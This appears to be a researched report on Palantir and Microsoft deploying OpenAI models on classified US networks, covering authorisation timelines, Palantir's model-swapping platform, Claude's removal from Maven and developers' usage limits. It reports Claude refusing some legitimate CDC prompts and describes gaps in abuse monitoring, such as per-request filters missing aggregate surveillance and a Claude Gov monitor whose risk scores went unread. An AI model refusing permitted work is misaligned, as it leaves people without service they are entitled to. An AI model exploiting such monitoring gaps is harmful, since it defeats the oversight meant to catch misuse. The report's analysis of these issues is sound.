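# Palantir, Microsoft and OpenAI's models on classified US networks

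## What Palantir and Microsoft agreed in August 2024

On 8 August 2024, Palantir and Microsoft announced that they would bring OpenAI's large language models to the classified networks of the US military and intelligence agencies. The companies named GPT-4, which was then among the most capable large language models, programs that generate text or computer code in response to text. Microsoft would run the models in clouds it reserves for the government, and Palantir would connect them to the software its government customers use to gather and search their data. Most of the plan still needed official permission at the time. Microsoft received permission for its part between four days and about six months later, depending on how secret the data was.

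### The companies and their clouds

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered records into one structured view that staff can use to plan and act. Peter Thiel co-founded the company in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, was an early investor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and Palantir team up on AI for US defense*. The US government accounted for more than 40% of Palantir's revenue in the quarter before the deal (Bajwa and Dastin, 2024, *Palantir to deploy AI products on Microsoft Azure for U.S. government agencies*).

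Microsoft's cloud, Azure, rents out computing power and software. Alongside the commercial version, Microsoft runs Azure Government for unclassified official work, and Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret for classified work. Azure OpenAI Service is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft bills government customers for the models through their Azure subscriptions and provides the support itself, so an agency that uses GPT-4 this way deals with Microsoft, not OpenAI. OpenAI had dropped a blanket ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024. Palantir and Microsoft's August announcement included no OpenAI spokesperson and referred to "Microsoft's" language models.

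### Impact Levels, Top Secret and the air gap

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses providers on the department's behalf, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out four Impact Levels:

- IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control.
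- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, meaning data that is sensitive but not secret.
- IL5 adds unclassified systems that serve national security.
- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

A provider that passes receives a provisional authorisation, which allows it to host the department's work at that level. An office that then puts its own application on the cloud must meet further requirements, so the authorisation doesn't cover everything that a customer or contractor builds on the service. The military levels build on FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud services, to which DISA adds its own controls.

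The scale stops at Secret, and systems that hold Top Secret intelligence come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, a policy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). When it issued the directive, ODNI (2008) promised a single process of "certification and accreditation", with the same security requirements for every system. A 2015 revision, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, replaced those words with "security control assessment" and "security authorization". Companies and reporters still use both sets of terms, and in most accounts of the Azure clouds "accredited" and "authorised" mean the same thing.

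Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds are also air-gapped, meaning physically or logically cut off from the public internet. *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes the arrangement Microsoft first offered Azure Government customers, in which the models stayed in the commercial cloud and agencies reached them from outside it. That can't work on an air-gapped network, so someone has to install the model, and everything it needs to run, inside the network.

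Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in an environment isolated from the internet three months before the Palantir deal. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory have access. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, described the model as static, meaning that it can read a user's files but does not learn from them, so one user's secrets cannot appear in its answers to another. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Chappell said that agencies could still fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, and build workflows on top of it.

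The government had not yet accredited the system for real work. Chappell declined to give a date for accreditation because "the government has a say".

### What the companies announced

Palantir promised to deploy four products on all three of Microsoft's government clouds. Foundry integrates data and holds what Palantir calls the Ontology, a structured model of a customer's data that lists objects, the links between them and the actions users may take on them. Gotham is the defence and intelligence product. FedScoop's *Microsoft, Palantir partner to make AI and data tools available* describes it as a mission-planning platform, while Bajwa and Dastin wrote that it helps to locate targets on battlefields. Apollo controls the delivery of software and updates to the systems that run them. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, matters most for this report because it connects language models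 to a customer's data and tools.

Microsoft (2024) also said that Palantir would be "an early adopter" of Azure OpenAI Service in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. That phrase describes Palantir as a customer and gives it no exclusive right to the service. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in the same text, calling the company the first industry partner to deploy the service in classified environments. By April 2025 Microsoft was listing Palantir as one of several early adopters, alongside its work with the defence firms Anduril and Scale AI. Palantir did not commit itself exclusively to OpenAI either, and three months after the deal it announced access to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud.

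The companies said the combined product would be used for logistics, contracting, prioritisation and action planning, "and more". Logistics and contracting are office work. Prioritisation and action planning could mean almost anything, from ranking maintenance jobs to ranking targets, and the companies gave no example to clarify. They did not mention weapons or targeting, and they set out no limits on use beyond a general paragraph on responsible privacy standards and ethical AI practices. Microsoft's copy of the release says the product "will enable" operators to build such workloads, while Palantir's copy says it "will help enable" them to do so.

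Palantir and Microsoft would run bootcamps where agencies could try the product. The announcement did not list any agency as a buyer, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Palantir Aim to Sell AI to US Defense, Spy Agencies* (2024) treated the deal as a bid to sell software to the government. On the same day, Meyer (2024), in *Microsoft’s new alliance and Anduril’s sky-high $14 billion valuation*, noted that the agencies "still need to bite" and that the armed services disagreed about generative AI. The Space Force had paused its use over security concerns. The Army was more open to it but had no clear rules. Neither company published a price or the text of a contract. The legal notice under the announcement refers to "the amount and the terms of the contract", but this is standard wording for investors and gives no figure.

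The announcement made availability "subject to completion of authorization and accreditation by appropriate government agencies". On 8 August 2024, only one item in it was already in place. Palantir's federal cloud service, which includes Gotham, Foundry, AIP and Apollo, was authorised to run on Azure at IL5, which allowed its use for sensitive unclassified work. The companies described this authorisation in the present tense, although FedScoop used the future tense. The classified deployments, and the use of OpenAI's models in them, had been promised but were not yet in place.

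### How long authorisation took

Microsoft published the steps for its own service separately, and together they give a fairly complete timeline. The day counts below start from Microsoft's announcement that GPT-4 was in the Top Secret cloud, and from its announcement with Palantir.

| Date | Step for Azure OpenAI Service | Days since GPT-4 placement | Days since Palantir deal |
|---|---|---|---|
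| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud, without accreditation | 0 | – |
| 8 August 2024 | Palantir and Microsoft announce their deal | 93 | 0 |
| 12 August 2024 | FedRAMP High in Azure Government, with GPT-4o | 97 | 4 |
| 3 September 2024 | IL4 and IL5 in Azure Government | 119 | 26 |
| 16 January 2025 | Top Secret, under Directive 503, with GPT-4o | 254 | 161 |
| Early February 2025 | IL6 in the Secret cloud | about 275 | about 180 |
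| 16 April 2025 | Microsoft announces the IL6 authorisation | 344 | 251 |

Microsoft has given two dates for Azure OpenAI's FedRAMP High authorization. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) puts it in September 2024, along with IL4 and IL5. The company's post from the time, *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024), dates it to 12 August, and an editor's note of 3 September adds IL4 and IL5. The August date is right, because trade reporters covered the authorization that month. Microsoft was catching up with its rivals. Google's equivalent service had reached FedRAMP High in May and Amazon's a few weeks before Microsoft's, according to Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval*.

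The start and end dates of the 254-day wait are both approximate. Manson reported that GPT-4 had gone live on 2 May, the Thursday before the announcement, which would make the wait 259 days. Microsoft published the news of the permission on 16 January, but officials may have signed it somewhat earlier. GPT-4 was the model that went into the Top Secret cloud in May, but Microsoft named its successor, GPT-4o, when the permission came through.

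Top Secret authorization likely came before Secret because different authorities decide them. Directive 503 governs the Top Secret cloud, while DISA grants IL6, and neither decision has to wait for the other.

All of these steps concern Microsoft's service. The August announcement had also made authorisation of Palantir's products a condition, but none of Microsoft's posts about these steps reports one for the Secret or Top Secret Azure clouds. In April 2025 Microsoft still described Palantir as an early adopter in those clouds, without saying which agency, if any, was using the two companies' products together.

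### What the assessors look at

Much of DISA's guide concerns places, people and procedures. Assessors look at where the provider keeps data and under whose legal jurisdiction, how it separates Impact Levels, and how it uses the department's data. They also check its facilities and the background investigations of its staff. The guide also covers supply-chain risk, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), incident reporting and the disposal of old storage media. After authorisation, the provider is continuously monitored and must put significant changes through a control process. FedRAMP works similarly, with documents, tests and audits by independent assessors.

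Nothing in the guide's table of contents covers whether a language model's answers are correct. Chappell said that accreditation for Top Secret would cover how the model is deployed and how its output reaches the user, which is closer to that question, but the criteria for that are not public. An authorisation is evidence that a service can hold secrets at a given level, but little evidence of how well the model interprets an intelligence report.

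Even on security, it is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP's reviewers complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for a large Microsoft cloud product, which the programme then authorised anyway. The investigation covered FedRAMP, not the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Outsiders have no comparable view of the reviews of those clouds, so they can't tell whether those reviews were stricter.

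Microsoft is more specific about customers' data. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), which announced the Top Secret authorisation, it promises that prompts and answers stay inside that cloud, that OpenAI cannot see them and that nobody uses them to train other models. This confidentiality is the point of the arrangement for an intelligence agency, and it also means OpenAI cannot see what users ask its model to do.

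### Why the classified clouds fall behind

Microsoft can offer a new OpenAI model in its commercial cloud on the day it is released. An isolated cloud needs its own copy of the model, installed across the air gap, and its own processors, because it cannot use outside capacity. Every change to an authorised service also goes through change control. Even Azure Government, which is not a classified cloud, gets services late, and Sanfilippo (2024), in *Azure Government*, warns customers that their arrival "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

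The delay varies considerably. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 into both its Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026. *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) calls it the newest frontier reasoning model in Microsoft's range and attributes the accelerated release to demand from government customers. The post mentions no new authorisation, which suggests that later models can enter under the service's existing authorisation without repeating the 2024 wait.

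On the public record, the gap then widened again. Sanfilippo's analysis, updated in August 2026, still lists GPT-5.2 as the model in the two classified clouds. The GPT-5.6 models reached Azure Government in September, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) does not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) released GPT-6.2 to commercial customers, ten months after it last announced a new model for the classified clouds.

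Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, the company's public list of models for AIP, also shows newer models available to commercial customers than to government ones. At the start of December 2026, it listed GPT-5.6 through Azure up to IL5, and GPT-6.2 through Azure for commercial customers only. The list has no column for IL6 or Top Secret. Military users may well have newer models than these announcements suggest. A senior Pentagon official quoted by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke of "newer versions" of ChatGPT on Maven, the military system Palantir built, but did not name the version or the cloud.

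## The case for one platform with interchangeable models

Palantir deals with ageing models by replacing them, and Sankar was arguing for this before the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic. In an April 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), he said that Palantir's approach from the start had been to run several models. He argued that open models, which anyone can download, had caught up with closed ones, and that developers retire their old models. The original GPT-4, which Palantir and Microsoft had named in their announcement eight months earlier, was already gone. An organisation that had built its software around GPT-4 alone would have had to rework it.

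On this view, the lasting value lies in the software around the model, which connects it to an organisation's data, controls who may see what and turns answers into actions. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, put it more bluntly on CNBC in June 2026, saying that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to *Alex Karp* (2026), a summary of the interview.

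A choice of models should also protect the government from depending on any one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who oversees research and engineering, agrees from the customer's side. Vincent reported that he told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month.

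Some of the best support for Palantir's view comes from GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for using commercial models on unclassified work. An official who uses it told Vincent that other software cannot call its models, staff cannot build agents with it, and it cannot access an email inbox. The official estimated that 20 minutes of work at home with a paid Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's guess, and the two setups also use different models, but the official attributed the gap to the lack of connections to other software.

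### One request, step by step

The following example is invented, but its steps follow *AIP architecture*, Palantir's technical description of the platform. Suppose a logistics officer asks which units will run out of generator filters in the next ten days and what to do about it.

1. AIP checks what the officer may see. Access depends on the officer's role, the markings on the data and the purpose of the work. The same controls bind any AI agent that takes part.
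2. AIP searches the Ontology for the filters, the units that need them, the depots that hold them and the shipments on their way. Palantir's tools have already gathered these records from separate databases.
3. AIP sends the question and the relevant records to a language model. The model can call on other tools, such as a program that forecasts demand.
4. The model proposes an action, such as moving 40 filters from one depot to another. The Ontology already defines a stock transfer, so the proposal matches something the software can carry out.
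5. The officer approves, changes or rejects the transfer.
6. AIP logs what the officer and the model did, and how each step led to the next, so that an auditor can retrace them.

The language model handles only the middle of this sequence. The agency can change the model without changing the permissions, the data, the approval step or the log. Developers can also use AIP's testing tool, AIP Evals, to run the same test cases on different models and see how much the answers vary between runs. An agency could therefore test a replacement before relying on it.

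The customer chooses whether to require the human approval in step 5. Palantir advertises workflows that mix human checks with "entirely autonomous operations". The log can show that the officer approved a transfer, but not whether the model had read the stock records correctly.

Palantir's description also covers more than the military seems to have used on its classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software on those networks, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons.

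### How other models reached Palantir's customers

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available in AIP on Amazon's cloud. The models ran through Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and hosting models, inside a Palantir environment that already had IL6 accreditation. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) reproduces the announcement, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* also reported the IL6 hosting.

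Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models received IL6 authorisation about three months later, so Claude had a head start at the Secret level, in an environment that Palantir ran. The companies offered little evidence of what Claude could do there. The one result they cited came from an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

In April 2025 Anthropic also joined FedStart, a programme that lets other software firms run their products inside Palantir's already authorised government environment. In AIP, Claude is a component of Palantir's product, whereas a firm in FedStart offers the government its own product. Palantir therefore has a role even when an agency doesn't want AIP.

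Other developers made agreements directly with the Defense Department. OpenAI announced one on 27 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that xAI had agreed to let the department use its model, Grok, in classified systems. The department was still trying to bring in Google in early March, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). These agreements allow a model onto the network, but someone still has to connect it to Maven.

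In June 2026 Palantir launched what it calls an engine for training and running Nvidia's open Nemotron models in government environments, including classified ones (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). An agency can keep its own copy of an open model, which protects it better than a second closed supplier would, because the developer cannot withdraw the model or switch it off. However, the engine also collects records of how staff use the model and trains it further on them. The more an agency does this, the harder the model will probably be to replace. The agency would also still depend on Palantir, because the engine runs on Palantir's AIP, Foundry, Ontology and Apollo.

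For unclassified work, government customers now have a wide choice. Palantir gives these examples in its list of models for AIP:

| Model | Cloud service | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | Azure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | Amazon Bedrock | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 (experimental) | Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
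| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen (experimental) | Google Vertex | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bedrock and Vertex are Amazon's and Google's services for running AI models. Under the 2024 plan, Palantir's government customers could get OpenAI's models only through Azure, but that is no longer the case. The list stops at IL5, so it doesn't show which models are available for classified work.

### Authorised, installed and used

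By early 2025 Microsoft had permission to run OpenAI's models at every level up to Top Secret. A year later, reporters were overlooking those models. In *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, Goldman (2026) called Anthropic the only large commercial AI maker with models approved for use at the Pentagon. Ma wrote that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised in classified settings.

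Taken literally, Ma's statement is wrong, and Goldman's is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's authorisations. DISA had granted IL6 to Azure OpenAI Service a year earlier, and GPT-5.2 was already in both of Microsoft's classified clouds. Scientific American was more careful, calling Claude the only language model "publicly known" to be operating on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The reports make more sense if "approved" meant that people were using the model. Even after officials authorise a service and engineers install the model, staff can't use it until an office connects it to an application, gets permission for that application and trains people to use it.

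Microsoft's posts show only that OpenAI's models were authorised and installed, whereas there is evidence that Claude was used. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described Anthropic's products as being used in US operations in Iran. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported that Maven, which included Claude, was part of that campaign. There is no comparable public account of the Pentagon using an OpenAI model from Azure's classified clouds before February 2026. Intelligence agencies may well have used one in the Top Secret cloud, but they have not said so publicly.

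Michael explained Claude's position by saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers. This supports Palantir's claim that the connecting work matters most, but it counts against the claim that a choice of models protects the government, because a second model was of little use until someone had connected and tested it. Palantir had promised in August 2024 to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Seventeen months later, after the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Michael worried that a refusal or an outage might leave troops at risk. He told the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the department depended on one supplier "without another alternative", Ma reported.

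### Replacing Claude in Maven

The dispute then tested Palantir's claim. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. The Defense Department had six months to phase them out.

Early accounts disagreed about how hard it would be to change models. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), two people familiar with Maven said that the system contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

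Karp's remarks were closer to the second account. On 12 March he told CNBC that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would "probably" work with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). This was odd, because Palantir sells the platform on its choice of models. He may have meant the classified systems, where Claude was the model in use. On the same day he told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs". Both remarks can be true, because Palantir can control the software around a model and still have a lot to change when the model is removed.

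Part of that work is technical. Developers adjust prompts to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently. Models also differ in the features they offer. Palantir notes that Grok 4.6, as supplied through Amazon for IL2 to IL5, does not support a feature that keeps answers in a fixed format that other software can read. A workflow that needs this format would have to change before it could use Grok. That example comes from unclassified systems, but the same problem could arise on classified ones.

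Any replacement also needs time to pass security reviews before it reaches a classified network. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users have learned by trial and error where Claude tends to go wrong, and Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

The change took months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that the transition could not start for more than a month, Bloomberg reported. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months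 ago". If Stanley and Michael were both right, Palantir finished its part between mid-April and about mid-July, roughly seven to twenty weeks after Trump's order.

That is slower than "simple" suggests, but it is quick for software on a classified network. Palantir's part also switched over before the rest, some of which still had not moved after Trump's six months ended. This counts in favour of the platform, although the department may have dealt with Maven first because it mattered most.

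Sankar made a stronger claim on CBS on 11 October, saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open ones such as Nemotron, and that the people building applications chose among them. Stan does not give the cloud or classification level for any of these models.

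The replacement itself is well supported, since Michael had said much the same a month earlier, but the claim that it had no operational impact is not. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, but he gave no measurements. Before the change, Pentagon staff had told Reuters that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up, according to DIGIT. A contractor who compared Claude with Grok said that Grok's answers were inconsistent. Grok could be both faster and less consistent, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. Users may also have preferred the newer ChatGPT partly because the Claude version in Maven was older.

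Palantir has a commercial interest in models being interchangeable. It does not train frontier models, but it increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which organisations use them, as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* points out. If customers can switch models, developers have to compete for a place on Palantir's platform while the customers stay with Palantir. Sankar said on CBS that the ability to switch models was driving the company's commercial growth. Palantir's Maven-related contracts alone could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters.

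The department may also have replaced its dependence on one model supplier with dependence on Palantir. In March 2026 it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Michael wants several suppliers of models on the same terms, but that would not provide a second supplier for the platform. An agency that left Palantir would have to rebuild its Ontology, permissions and workflows elsewhere, which would probably be much harder than replacing Claude was.

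Sankar also claimed on CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He did not say how much of the gain came from the model and how much from Maven. An independent evaluator could find out more by comparing the same kinds of task before and after Claude's removal, measuring the time each task took, the errors in the result, and how often staff corrected or rejected the model's proposals. The evaluator would also need to know how many hours Palantir's engineers spent on the change and whether any workflows stopped working during it.

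AIP's logs may already hold much of this information. Claude is no longer in Maven, so new tests of it there would be hard to run, and the "before" figures would have to come from records that Palantir or the department kept.

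## The case for developers keeping a say over use

When Palantir removed Claude from Maven, Anthropic's rules on Claude's use stopped applying there. Anthropic and OpenAI both think a developer should have some say over how its models are used, even when the customer is a government. They argue that whoever builds a model knows best where it fails, and so should be able to rule out some uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Defense Department in a January 2026 email that the company's limits on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. The email appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

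A developer's technical knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare better than its limit on surveillance. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that objection would presumably lapse once a model could. On surveillance, Anthropic made one technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also objected that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about law and politics, and building language models gives a company no special authority on either. Anthropic was fairly open about this, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

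### Whose rules apply on Azure

In 2023, while OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses, the Pentagon reportedly experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* credits the story to WIRED, which relied on unnamed sources. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was governed by Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. DISA did not authorise the service for sensitive defence data until September 2024, so any 2023 experiments that followed the rules must have used less sensitive material.

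TechRadar reports that Azure OpenAI was not subject to the same policies as OpenAI's own service. The Pentagon could therefore avoid OpenAI's ban by getting the same models from Microsoft.

OpenAI removed its blanket ban in January 2024. According to The Intercept (2024), the researchers Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West pointed at the time to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in the company and resold its software. Seven months later, Microsoft and Palantir promised GPT-4 to classified customers through Azure. The ban would not have governed the Azure service even if it had still been in place. OpenAI's part in government work can also be hard to trace because, as Fortune (2024) noted, contract records may list only the partner firm.

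Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services sets the rules that do apply on Azure. The April 2025 version has no clause on the military or weapons. Microsoft does single out some government users, forbidding US state and local police to use the services for facial recognition, so it probably left out armed forces deliberately.

Some of the general clauses would still rule out much military and intelligence work if Microsoft applied them literally. Customers may not use the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals", which would rule out planning strikes on people. They also may not persistently track someone through personal data without that person's consent. Other clauses are looser. An application whose decisions may physically harm someone must have "appropriate human oversight", which implies that such decisions are allowed if a person supervises them.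 The ban on malware covers only unlawful attacks.

Microsoft can't be reading the strictest clauses literally while it sells to military planners and intelligence agencies. It may have agreed to different terms with them, but those contracts aren't public.

Under the public code, a customer that Microsoft judges to be in breach may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". The Defense Department later accused Anthropic of seeking this sort of power over military operations.

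### Who can see the prompts

A company can't act on a breach of its rules that it doesn't know about. In Azure's commercial cloud, automatic filters check each prompt and answer, and Microsoft's staff may analyse them for signs of misuse. Some customers can apply to change this monitoring. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review.

Some abuse-monitoring features do not work in the unclassified Azure Government cloud, and customers must take their own steps to detect misuse, according to Sanfilippo. The content filters are on by default, but an agency can apply for modified ones.

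Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* says that OpenAI can't see any of this traffic. Palantir promises in *AIP security and privacy* that every outside company hosting models for AIP discards each prompt as soon as the model has answered, that none of these companies' staff can read it, and that nobody uses it to retrain the model.

An agency with secrets needs this protection, because a prompt about an informant is as sensitive as the informant's file. But it also stops a developer from discovering that someone is breaking the developer's rules. An analyst's request to summarise one man's phone contacts could be ordinary counter-terrorism work. Ten thousand such requests about people who attended a protest would be mass surveillance, but a filter that checks each request separately and keeps none of them could easily miss it. AIP's logs might reveal the pattern,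 but only to people the agency allows to read them.

Palantir's promise does not cover classified clouds. Microsoft has made its own promise for the Top Secret cloud, but it isn't publicly known whether its cleared staff look for misuse there.

### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic wrote its own rules for the military but had few ways to enforce them. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for these partners was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

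The US District Court for the Northern District of California described that policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not access the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Anthropic still had some influence over what it delivered. It could decline to supply the next model, which would matter after a year or two because each new Claude model has to replace the old one completely, unlike an ordinary software update. It could also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals still work on an isolated network, where the developer can see nothing, as long as the model can detect what the user is trying to do.

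A model's refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access that suited the agency's work.

### What OpenAI says it can enforce

OpenAI presents its agreement of 27 February 2026 as an improvement on Anthropic's. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) sets three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, including classifiers, programs that check for signs of forbidden use. Cleared engineers and safety researchers are to be "in the loop", and OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its terms. OpenAI says the models will run only in the cloud,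 in classified environments, but does not name the cloud or the classification levels.

The red lines are firmer in OpenAI's summary than in the contract language it published. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons bars the department from letting the system direct them independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. But the published extract gives a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons, and it doesn't say that the current versions of the other laws and policies will keep applying.

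OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected. It doesn't apply to software that ranks targets for a person to approve.

On 2 March the two sides added a clause that forbids the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, including through personal data the government buys. Because the clause covers only intentional spying, it doesn't address Amodei's technical worry that a model could collect more than its user meant it to.

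The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. It's unclear whether those services include the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. If they don't, the NSA could use GPT-5.2 in Azure's Top Secret cloud under Microsoft's terms, and OpenAI's red lines would not apply.

OpenAI's approach to enforcement could work on an isolated network. Classifiers can run beside the model, and cleared staff can read the alerts inside the network. Claude Gov already had such a monitor, but no one from the developer was there to read its scores. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's version does better. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company had released only snippets of the contract. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He later apologised for the memo's tone,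 and he was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company lost.

| | OpenAI's models on Azure, through Palantir | Claude Gov, through partners | OpenAI's direct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Azure's government clouds, planned up to Top Secret | Partners' platforms, some of them classified | Classified cloud, not named |
| Who writes the rules | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI and the department |
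| Who sees the prompts | The customer, but not OpenAI; Microsoft's role in classified clouds is unclear | The customer, but not Anthropic | The customer, OpenAI's classifiers and perhaps its cleared staff |
| Who can stop the service | Microsoft, under its public terms | Anthropic can withhold new models but can't switch off a delivered one | OpenAI, by ending the contract |

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

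The Defense Department wanted a model that seldom refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, numbered P00003, that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document updates a 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million. It requires OpenAI to deliver work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an update with that number.

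OpenAI says the document is an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the department took it out of the final contract. The department says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days later the lawyer said the document was not final and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The 27 February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

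Even by OpenAI's account, the department proposed the phrase, so there is little doubt about what it wanted. It is less clear how such a model would behave. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower. Consumer ChatGPT declines to help prioritise air strikes, and a military planner can't use a model that refuses such requests. A model could answer them while separate classifiers still checked for surveillance of Americans. But if the classifiers failed, or nobody read their alerts, there would be few refusals left as a backup.

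### The fear of a supplier's veto

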